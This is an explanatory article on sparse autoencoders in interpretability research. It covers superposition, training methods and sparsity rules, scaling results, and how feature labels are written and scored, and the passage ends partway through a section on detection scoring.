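# Sparse autoencoder features: from language models to other generative models

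## What sparse autoencoders decompose, and which generative models they are applied to

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a learned set of thousands or millions. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can name, such as apostrophes or text inside parentheses. This has made SAEs a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. The method took its present form on language models in 2023, and researchers have since applied it to generators of images, video, proteins, DNA, music and speech.

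### Activation vectors, neurons and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. This vector can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies two small models whose residual-stream activation vectors have 512 and 1,024 numbers per token.

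The residual stream is the running vector to which every attention block and MLP adds its output. Each MLP also has an internal vector whose entries, called neurons, have each passed through a nonlinear function. In the simplest case, this function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that one could apply any invertible linear map to a word embedding (the vector with which a model represents a word) and undo it in the weights that follow. The model would behave identically, but the entries of the embedding would be completely different. The same is true of the residual stream, so there is no reason to expect a single entry of it to mean anything. The ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. Individual neurons therefore have at least a chance of corresponding to concepts,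 meaning properties that a person can name.

Individual neurons often do not correspond to single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. In an older example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Neurons like these, which respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, are called polysemantic. An observer who sees that the language model neuron is active learns little about the text.

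### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activation vectors. The further the vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present, and when several concepts are present their directions add up. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". The concepts themselves can be complicated functions of the input. Elhage and colleagues expect them to be highly nonlinear, and claim linearity only for the step from concepts to activation vector. They suggest that training might favour this format because a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can pick out a concept in one step if that concept is a direction.

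A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions. If a network gave each concept its own perpendicular direction, 512 dimensions would hold only 512 concepts, which seems very few for a model of all written text. But the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use these directions to store more concepts than they have dimensions, with some interference between the concepts.

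In the smallest case, three arrows of length 1 extend from one point in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each represents a concept. Projecting the activation vector onto an arrow gives the strength of that concept, with negative results set to zero, as in a ReLU.

- If only the first concept is present, the projections are 1, −½ and −½. After the ReLU the reading is 1, 0, 0, which is exact.
- If the first and second occur together, their sum points directly away from the third arrow. The reading is ½, ½, 0: the right concepts at half strength.
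- If all three occur at full strength, the arrows cancel, and the network holds the same vector as when none is present.

So the scheme works as long as the concepts rarely coincide. If each appears independently on one input in a hundred, two or more coincide on about three inputs in ten thousand, and the plane can hold a third concept with almost no loss.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can produce such arrangements. Their toy network takes an input x with n entries, one per concept. Each entry is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into m dimensions, h = Wx, and then reconstructs it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on the more important concepts. With five concepts, two dimensions and S = 0, the network gives the two most important concepts perpendicular directions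 and drops the rest. At S = 0.8 it stores four concepts as two pairs of opposite directions, and at S = 0.9 it stores all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

The difference comes from how overlap between concepts' directions affects the loss. Storing another concept lowers the error on that concept but raises the error on every concept whose direction overlaps with it. In the linear version, the added error always cancels this gain. With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds no error when only one concept is active, so the solutions tend to have directions that point away from each other.

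In the same experiments, when two concepts always occurred together and the network had too few dimensions to represent them separately, it merged them into a single direction for their sum and discarded their difference. No dictionary learned later can separate concepts that the network has merged. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize" from these small networks to real models.

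### Polysemanticity without superposition

Superposition is one explanation for the observation that neurons are polysemantic. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest, the concepts have exactly perpendicular directions that do not line up with the neurons.

Bricken and colleagues add a counterexample in which a network has a single neuron, either on or off, and the data contain four equally common, mutually exclusive concepts, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one concept, the network predicts that concept's token perfectly and spreads its prediction evenly over three tokens in the other cases, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron responds to two concepts, the network always spreads its prediction over two tokens,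 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, although nothing is in superposition. From this and their failed attempts to train models with monosemantic neurons, they concluded that it is more practical to take a trained model as it is and decompose its activations.

In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the superposition account on different grounds. It argues that most neurons described as polysemantic only appear to be. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V-shaped contour and also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames. In Cammarata's view, a neuron starts with one meaning and develops others from it, which he calls recursive generalization. For example, a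 language neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy".

The essay's figures are hard to compare. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. A preliminary audit of a larger and newer model, Qwen3-32B, put the figure at roughly 90% of "neuron poles". The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not like-for-like. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and doubts that this kind of reading can ever guarantee a complete picture.

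If Cammarata is right, the case for training an SAE on MLP neurons is weaker, since the neurons might be interpretable enough without one. It is less clear that this weakens the case for training one on the residual stream. The residual stream has no neurons to read, so interpreting it requires looking for directions.

The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that a network could be built entirely from linear directions in superposition and still have many directions that match no human concept. An SAE could then work as intended but return units that nobody can name.

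### From natural images to language models

The idea of explaining data as a sum of a few elements from a large learned set began with images. Olshausen and Field (1996) asked, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, why simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to edges of a particular place, orientation and scale. They trained an algorithm to reconstruct patches of natural photographs from elements of which only a few were active at a time, and the learned elements resembled the receptive fields of those cells. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) studied codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, which is the geometry of superposition, twenty-five years before the toy models of it. Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, still treat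 the representation of information as a problem that neuroscience and artificial intelligence share.

Early work on language applied sparse coding, or dictionary learning, to word embeddings. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed that the embedding of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its senses (the garment, the drawn match), and used sparse coding to recover them. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues (2021) applied the method to a transformer's internal activations instead of fixed word vectors, using a single dictionary for all layers of the residual stream.

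In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues replaced the classical algorithms with a sparse autoencoder, the former mainly on residual streams and the latter on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because it copes with billions of activation vectors. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract information from the activations that the model itself has no means of using. The result is a decomposition of the form

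x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where x is the activation vector, b a constant offset, each d a direction of length 1, and each f a number that is zero for most inputs. A feature is one learned unit of the SAE, with its direction d and its activation f, and all the directions together form the dictionary. Much of the literature, Elhage and colleagues included, also uses "feature" for whatever the network itself represents. The two are easily confused, and a learned feature may track a concept well, badly or not at all.

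### Diffusion models

Most image and video generators are diffusion models, which gradually turn noise into a picture. In training, a program mixes a real image with random noise in varying proportions, and the network learns to predict the noise in the mixture. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise, removes part of the predicted noise, and repeats. Each pass is called a denoising step. Generating an image typically takes about twenty to fifty steps, though developers have trained faster versions that need only a handful.

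Many of these models denoise a smaller array called the latent instead of the image's pixels. A separate autoencoder, unrelated to SAEs, compresses the image into the latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into an image. In the first versions of the open model Stable Diffusion, an image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values per pixel becomes a latent of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers per position, which is 48 times smaller.

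The denoising network is usually a U-Net or a diffusion transformer. A U-Net shrinks the array in stages and then enlarges it again, with connections between stages of the same size. A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches and treats them as tokens, so it has a residual stream like a language model. In both designs, a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and attention layers let each image position draw on them. Each activation vector belongs to one position, layer, and denoising step. A layer with 16 by 16 positions therefore produces 12,800 vectors per image over fifty steps, and a feature active at a given position in an early step may be inactive there later. In a video model, the positions also span the video's duration.

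### Transformers over tokens that are not words

Other generative models apply the transformer to biological sequences instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty standard kinds, and a protein language model treats each amino acid in the chain (a residue) as a token. Genome models do the same with the four nucleotides of DNA, and some replace much of the attention with other mechanisms that handle very long sequences with less computation. Many protein models learn to fill in hidden residues instead of predicting the next one, so they are not generators in the strict sense, although one can sample new sequences from them.

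Sound requires an extra stage because a recording, unlike text, is not already made of discrete symbols. A neural codec cuts the waveform into short frames, often about fifty per second, and replaces each frame with a few whole numbers that refer to entries in learned tables. A transformer predicts these audio codes frame by frame, and the codec's decoder turns them back into sound. All these networks have an activation vector for every token at every layer, so an SAE can take those vectors as input with little change.

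### The steps of the procedure

Researchers run the model on a large body of data, collect the activation vectors at one layer, and train the SAE on them. They then measure L0, the average number of features active on one activation vector, and explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. Reducing L0 usually reduces explained variance.

To label a feature, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate it most and writes a short description. The automated interpretability score measures how well a model can predict the feature's activations from the label alone. A label can fit the strongest examples but fail on others, so researchers also measure specificity and sensitivity. Specificity is how often the labeled concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the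 concept is present. Neither measure shows whether the network uses the feature. To test that, researchers intervene on the feature and observe how the output changes. In ablation, they set its activation to zero. In steering, they set the activation to a chosen value or add the feature's direction to the network's activations.

A few convincing features are weak evidence about the thousands of others, so researchers then test the dictionary as a whole. They check whether a second training run produces the same features, and whether the dictionary does better than simpler alternatives such as single neurons, random directions or principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most). For models that do not produce text, researchers train the SAE in much the same way, but they have to base labels and tests on images, annotated sequences or recordings.

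## Training a sparse autoencoder on a language model

Training an SAE leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Before training, researchers have to choose which activations to record, how many features to allow, how to keep most of them inactive, and how much data to use.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, computes the activation of each feature from the activation vector x:

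fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Each feature i has its own weights wᵢ and its own bias cᵢ. The second layer, the decoder, computes the weighted sum of directions given earlier:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts all of these weights, biases and directions to lower the average of the following loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the activations, and the constant λ sets its strength. Researchers want to limit the number of active features, but that number changes in jumps, so gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, has no slope to follow. The L1 penalty does have a slope, and it pushes activations down until many of them reach zero.

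The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ so that training can't lower it just by rescaling. If the penalty counted only the activations, training could halve every activation and double the length of every direction. The reconstruction and the number of active features would stay the same, but the penalty would halve, and repeating the step would bring it close to zero. Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at 1. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly et al. (2024) let the lengths vary and multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction, since rescaling leaves this product unchanged.

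To see how the loss is calculated, suppose an SAE for two-dimensional vectors has three directions of length 1, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The encoder uses the same directions as its weights, every encoder bias is −0.5, b is zero and λ is 0.1. For the input x = (2, 0), the projections onto the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Adding the bias gives 1.5, −1.5 and −1.5, and applying the ReLU gives the activations (1.5, 0, 0). The reconstruction is therefore (1.5, 0). The squared error is 0.25, the penalty is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, and the loss is 0.40.

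The right feature is active, but at 1.5 instead of 2. This systematic understatement is called shrinkage. Most of the shrinkage here comes from the bias. The penalty alone would cause very little, because if the activation f could take any value, (2 − f)² + 0.1f would be lowest at f = 1.95. Without the bias, the loss on this input would be only 0.20.

The bias is useful on other inputs because many of the dictionary's thousands of directions overlap slightly. If a different concept is present at strength 2 along a direction whose cosine with the first is 0.2, its projection onto the first direction is 0.4. A bias of −0.5 keeps the first feature off, but it also subtracts 0.5 from the activation whenever the feature should be on. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes this trade-off between preventing false alarms and estimating magnitudes accurately as a basic weakness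 of the ReLU encoder.

### Which activations

Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer transformer, in which each feature of the MLP neurons has an almost linear effect on next-token prediction. This let them check what a feature does as well as when it is active. They acknowledge that using such a simple model makes it less certain that their results hold for deeper ones.

Cunningham and colleagues mainly trained their SAEs on the residual streams of two deeper models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The encoder and decoder shared one set of directions, as in the example above, which halves the memory an SAE needs. Sharing directions did no harm on the residual stream, but it sometimes made the results worse on MLP activations.

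Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer entries than the MLP's internal vector, so an SAE on it takes less compute to train. A model may also spread one concept over the MLPs of several layers, and the residual stream contains the sum of their outputs. They chose the middle of the model because they expected it to contain the most abstract concepts.

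Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at a later point, five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They wanted a layer late enough to hold many concepts but not yet specialised in predicting the next token.

A single SAE can also be trained on all layers. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) treated the residual-stream vector at each layer as a separate training example. Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so the researchers expected a feature that became active at one layer to stay active at later ones. But on a single token, many features were active at only one layer, and that layer differed from token to token.

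The scale of the activations can differ between layers by several orders of magnitude, so researchers usually divide all vectors from a layer by a constant before training. The effect of λ depends on that constant, so values of λ from different studies are not directly comparable.

### How many features

The number of features is usually a multiple of the number of entries in the activation vector. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, from 1 to 256 times the number of neurons, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. No size is obviously correct, partly because a larger dictionary often splits a general feature into several specific ones.

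Templeton and colleagues trained three much larger dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which is fewer than one in 100,000 for the largest dictionary. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in all three.

Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, which Templeton and colleagues defined as staying at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead features was 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many live features, roughly 12 million compared with 2.7 million.

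The ReLU is why dead features rarely recover. If the value before the ReLU is negative on every input, a small change to the feature's weights has no effect on the output. The gradient for those weights is then zero, so gradient descent doesn't change them and the feature stays off.

Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead features by resampling: at intervals during training, they found features that had been inactive for a long time and reset their encoder weights to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues instead initialized the encoder weights to the decoder directions and added a second loss, which trains a group of dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. This gives the dead features a gradient again. Only 7% of the features in their 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 were dead, compared with up to 90% without these measures. The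 training method therefore probably caused the high share of dead features in the 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, rather than a lack of further concepts in the model.

### Which sparsity rule

The shrinkage in the example disappears if the SAE has no bias and keeps only the largest activation. The projections of x = (2, 0) are 2, −1 and −1, so the activations become (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is exact. This SAE also drops the projection of 0.4 in the other case, as long as another feature has a larger one.

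This is the TopK rule with k = 1. In general, a TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Its loss is the squared error alone, since the rule already guarantees sparsity. Gao and colleagues adopted it partly because researchers can set k directly, whereas with an L1 penalty they have to try several values of λ to reach the L0 they want. At equal L0, TopK also reconstructed activations more accurately than the ReLU version, and its advantage grew with dictionary size.

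Gated SAEs, which came slightly earlier, keep the L1 penalty but limit what it affects. The encoder of a ReLU SAE uses one number to determine both whether a feature is active and how strongly. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) calculates these separately and applies the penalty only to the first. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, this removed the shrinkage, and the SAE needed about half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction. Because a gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation to train, the paper compared it with ordinary SAEs that had 50% more features.

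More accurate reconstruction did not clearly make the features easier to understand. In a blinded test, raters judged whether 342 features were interpretable, scoring "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

JumpReLU SAEs achieve the same separation more simply by giving each feature a threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it stay the same. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 would remove the false 0.4 and keep the true 2. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also replace the L1 penalty with a penalty on the number of active features, so the penalty no longer grows with the size of an activation.

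The missing slope is a problem here too, because moving a threshold slightly usually leaves the number of active features on a given input unchanged. But over a large set of inputs, some values always lie close to the threshold, so the *average* loss changes smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this change from the values in a narrow window around the threshold. Raising the threshold turns off the features in that window, which lowers the penalty by λ for each one but makes the reconstruction worse. Training moves the threshold towards the point where these two effects balance.

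On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs and took less compute to train, because they do not have to sort the activations. However, both types produced more features that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These features tended to be harder to interpret, though they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000 features.

Another drawback of TopK is that it allows the same number of features for every token, however simple or complicated the context. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes applying the limit to a whole batch instead. With 1,000 vectors and k = 50, the SAE keeps the 50,000 largest activations in the batch, so one vector may have 20 active features and another 90. This improves reconstruction at the same average L0, but the paper does not directly test whether the features are equally interpretable.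 After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch-wide limit. Otherwise, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, the features active on one input would depend on the other inputs in the batch.

Matryoshka SAEs address feature absorption, a different problem that can arise under any of these rules. A code is sparser if one feature represents what would otherwise take two. If a dictionary has a feature for question marks and another for punctuation in general, the SAE can use one fewer active feature at question marks by keeping the general feature off and including its direction in the specific one. The general feature then stays off at question marks, even though its label suggests it should be active there.

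*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) puts the features in a fixed order and trains several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest contains only the first few features, each larger one adds more, and the largest contains them all. Each dictionary must reconstruct the input on its own. The smaller dictionaries have no later features to handle exceptions to the early ones, so the early features tend to stay general. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), this reduces absorption where concepts form a hierarchy. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that a second training run may still find different features.

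### How much data, and what more of it buys

Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors and judged that more data made the features sharper. Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary on 40 billion tokens. Smaller experiments take much less compute. Lawson and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on a single consumer graphics card in 12 to 24 hours.

The compute needed for training depends on the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount of compute, using more features means training for fewer steps. Templeton and colleagues trained many small SAEs to find the best balance. The loss fell approximately as a power law, meaning that each doubling of compute reduced it by about the same proportion. As compute increased, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The team used these trends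 to choose the settings for the 34-million-feature run.

Gao and colleagues found similar regularities for TopK SAEs on GPT-4. The number of tokens needed before the error stopped falling grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. Training ten times as many features therefore took about 4.5 times as many tokens. They expect this trend to fail eventually, because each feature would be active on fewer and fewer of the training tokens. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error with the same k.

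Gao and colleagues' results fit a formula with two terms. One shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the other depends only on k. At k = 32, the second term is about a fifth of the variance, which would remain unexplained no matter how many features one added. They suggest that some of the activation may be noise with no structure for a dictionary to capture.

These scaling laws describe reconstruction error, which is only a proxy for how useful the features are. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with an infinitely large dictionary and k = 1, which could assign a separate direction to every possible input. Its reconstruction and sparsity would both be perfect, but its features would explain nothing about the model.

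### Loss recovered

A reconstruction can have a small squared error and still omit information the language model uses. Researchers therefore replace the activation vectors with their reconstructions while the model is running and see how much worse it predicts the next token. They measure this by the increase in cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

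Bricken and colleagues report the result as loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations, and L_zero is the loss when those activations are set to zero. A perfect SAE would score 100%, and one no better than zeroing the activations would score 0%. Their dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79% of the loss, and one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

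They warn against reading these figures as the share of the model they had explained. They expect a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would take more features than the last. Some features that contribute to the score may also be polysemantic at low activations or impossible to interpret. Even if a dictionary recovered most of the loss, a person might still be unable to say what the layer does.

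The baseline causes a further problem on the residual stream, because setting the whole vector to zero destroys nearly everything the model has computed up to that point. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 12 when the vector is set to zero. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.2 recovers 98% of the difference, even though 0.2 can separate a good language model from a much weaker one. The 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% by this measure. Gao and colleagues prefer to compare training computation, and they calculate that GPT-4 with these reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computation.

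### Gemma Scope 2

Few researchers can afford to train large SAEs on many layers, so much later work uses SAEs that others have published. One of the largest collections is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 19 December. It covers Google's open Gemma 3 models in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

*Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. At four selected depths, the collection includes more sizes, up to about a million features for the residual stream, and target L0 values of 10, 50 and 150. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs with 262,000 features and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes.

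The design combines several of the fixes above. The SAEs use JumpReLU thresholds and Matryoshka training, and the sparsity penalty depends on how far L0 is from a chosen target, which gives some of the convenience of TopK. An additional penalty eliminates features that are active on more than 10% of tokens. For the chat versions of the models, McDougall and colleagues took the base models' SAEs and trained them further on conversations in which the chat models had written the replies.

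The collection also includes transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of an MLP from its input instead of reconstructing a single vector. They help researchers trace how features in one layer cause features in later ones. McDougall and colleagues write that there is still no agreed measure of an SAE's quality, and that they are now more interested in testing SAEs on practical tasks than in inventing new designs.

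### Training a sparse model instead

All of these methods decompose an already trained model. An alternative is to train a language model whose own neurons are sparse, so that no SAE is needed. Bricken and colleagues tried this without success. The models' neurons responded to several concepts even when only one neuron could be active at a time.

They explained this with the four-context argument given earlier, in which a single neuron achieves a lower loss by responding to two contexts than to one. The argument applies to cross-entropy loss, which language models use. With squared error, responding to two contexts has no advantage. If the neuron responds to one context, the prediction is perfect a quarter of the time and has an error of ⅔ otherwise, for an average of ½. If it responds to two, the error is always ½. An SAE trains on squared error, so the argument gives no reason to expect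 its features to become polysemantic in the same way.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, obtained a better result with a sparse language model. They trained a five-layer transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and applied the TopK rule to its MLPs. Each layer of their main model has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight are active on any token. They sampled 100 neurons and asked a language model to describe each one. The language model then used each description to distinguish texts that activate the neuron from texts that do not. Its average accuracy was 0.866, where guessing would give 0.5. An ordinary transformer with the same prediction loss scored 0.605, and one with the same number of neurons scored 0.667, so the improvement came mainly from sparsity rather than width.

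This does not refute the four-context argument, which concerns a network with too few neurons for its concepts, because the Sparse Transformer has many neurons for a very simple kind of text. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 while keeping the loss the same requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons, which suggests that avoiding the shortage might be practical. But they tested this only on small models, and they say their own model is too small to represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world. The score also favours strong activations, and Bricken and colleagues found that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when one looks only at their strongest examples.

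Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the MLP combined roughly 150 of the sparse neurons, much as the superposition hypothesis predicts for a layer that has to reproduce another layer's outputs with fewer neurons.

The sparse layer's output is built as a sum of eight known directions, so it can also be used to test SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on it with the correct number of features and the correct k. The SAE explained about 96% of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between a true direction and the closest one in the dictionary was only 0.465. With a transcoder, the average was 0.709.

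## Writing labels for features and scoring them

A trained SAE identifies each feature only by a number, so a person or a language model has to write its label after reading passages in which the feature is active. A second model then uses the label to predict the feature's activations in new text. The automated interpretability score measures how well these predictions match the actual activations.

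*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) developed this procedure for neurons, a few months before the first studies of SAE features in language models. GPT-4 wrote and scored a label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. According to OpenAI's summary, the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Slightly more than 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had a label that scored at least 0.8.

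### Writing a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the procedure for SAEs. They ran the language model over 10 million tokens of web text and took 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature. In each passage they marked the tokens on which the feature was active and listed each activation's strength. Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, generated the label from these passages. They estimated that labelling a million features this way would cost $200.

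Some features have too few examples to label. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% were active fewer than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% were never active. On text that more closely resembled the SAE's training data, only 1% were never active. The passages are also short, so a labeller can't recognise a feature that depends on something several paragraphs earlier.

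Stronger models write better labels, up to a point. OpenAI found that more capable models wrote higher-scoring labels, though GPT-4 still did worse than people. OpenAI also raised scores by asking GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and then revise its label. A year later, Paulo and colleagues found little difference between labels written by Llama 3.1 70B, the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a person. However, they had optimised their prompts for Llama, which may have put Claude at a disadvantage.

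### Choosing the examples

The simplest approach is to show the labeller only the passages that activate the feature most. Cunningham and colleagues ranked fragments of web text by activation and gave GPT-4 five of the top 20. The top fragments are usually the clearest examples, but a feature may also respond more weakly to something else. GPT-4 described one of their features as responding to the number 5, with weaker activation on personal names and some nouns. GPT-4 could mention the names only because some appeared in the same fragments as the strongest activations.

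Bricken and colleagues therefore divided the range between zero and a feature's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled passages from each. If the highest activation is 11, a passage with an activation of 1.5 is as likely to be sampled as one with 10.5, provided that their intervals contain equally many passages. A sample of only the 20 passages with the highest activations would contain nothing from the lower intervals.

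In the automated version, Claude 2 wrote the labels from 49 examples per feature. Ten came from the strongest activations, 24 from weaker ranges, and five from random text. The remaining ten contained the tokens that most strongly activate the feature, but in other contexts. For a feature that is active on "the" in text about machine learning, these would be passages on other subjects that contain "the", which help show that the word alone is not enough to activate the feature.

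Paulo and colleagues compared sampling methods on more than 500 features. Labels based on the strongest examples were short and specific. A judge using them was good at rejecting passages where the feature was inactive but missed many where it was weakly active. Labels based on the whole range of activation strengths caught more of the weak activations but were sometimes too broad to be informative. On average, the labels based on the strongest examples were less accurate. This difference would have disappeared if the researchers had scored the labels on only the strongest examples, as many earlier studies had.

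### Simulation

Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation. A model reads the label and a new passage, then predicts the feature's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated numbers. Cunningham and colleagues used ten 64-token fragments for each feature, five that strongly activated it and five chosen at random.

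EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' software, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad for this feature, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't". EleutherAI notes that simulation is biased towards broad labels.

For example, the sentence "We don't stop at this bus stop." has eight tokens if each word and the full stop count as one token. The feature has an activation of 8 on the first "stop" and 0 elsewhere. A simulator using the broad label predicts 8 for both occurrences of "stop" and 0 for the rest, so the correlation is about 0.65. If the second "stop" were a different word, the same label would score 1. Random passages seldom contain "stop", so testing on them rarely shows that the label is too broad.

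Bricken and colleagues included harder cases in their test. For each feature, Claude predicted the activations of 540 tokens, in 60 examples of nine tokens each. Of these examples, 30 came from across the activation range, 10 were random, and 20 contained the feature's strongest tokens in other contexts. The score was a rank correlation, which compares the order of the predicted and actual activations instead of their exact values.

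None of these samples resembles ordinary text, in which a typical feature is active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. Bricken and colleagues tried to correct for this by weighting each example by how common it would be in ordinary text. Almost all the weight fell on random passages in which the feature was inactive. A label could score well if it led Claude to predict zero nearly everywhere, but even a few false positives lowered the score sharply. With these weights, many features scored close to zero.

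### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that the more important question about a sparse feature is whether it is active at all. In detection, a judge model receives the label and a set of passages and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in each one.

Suppose the feature is active in ten passages and inactive in ten others, and the judge accepts nine of the active passages and three of the inactive ones. It classifies 90% of the active passages and 70% of the inactive ones correctly, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 0.8. This score does not measure activation strength, so it would be the same whether the feature was at its maximum in all nine accepted active passages or barely above zero.

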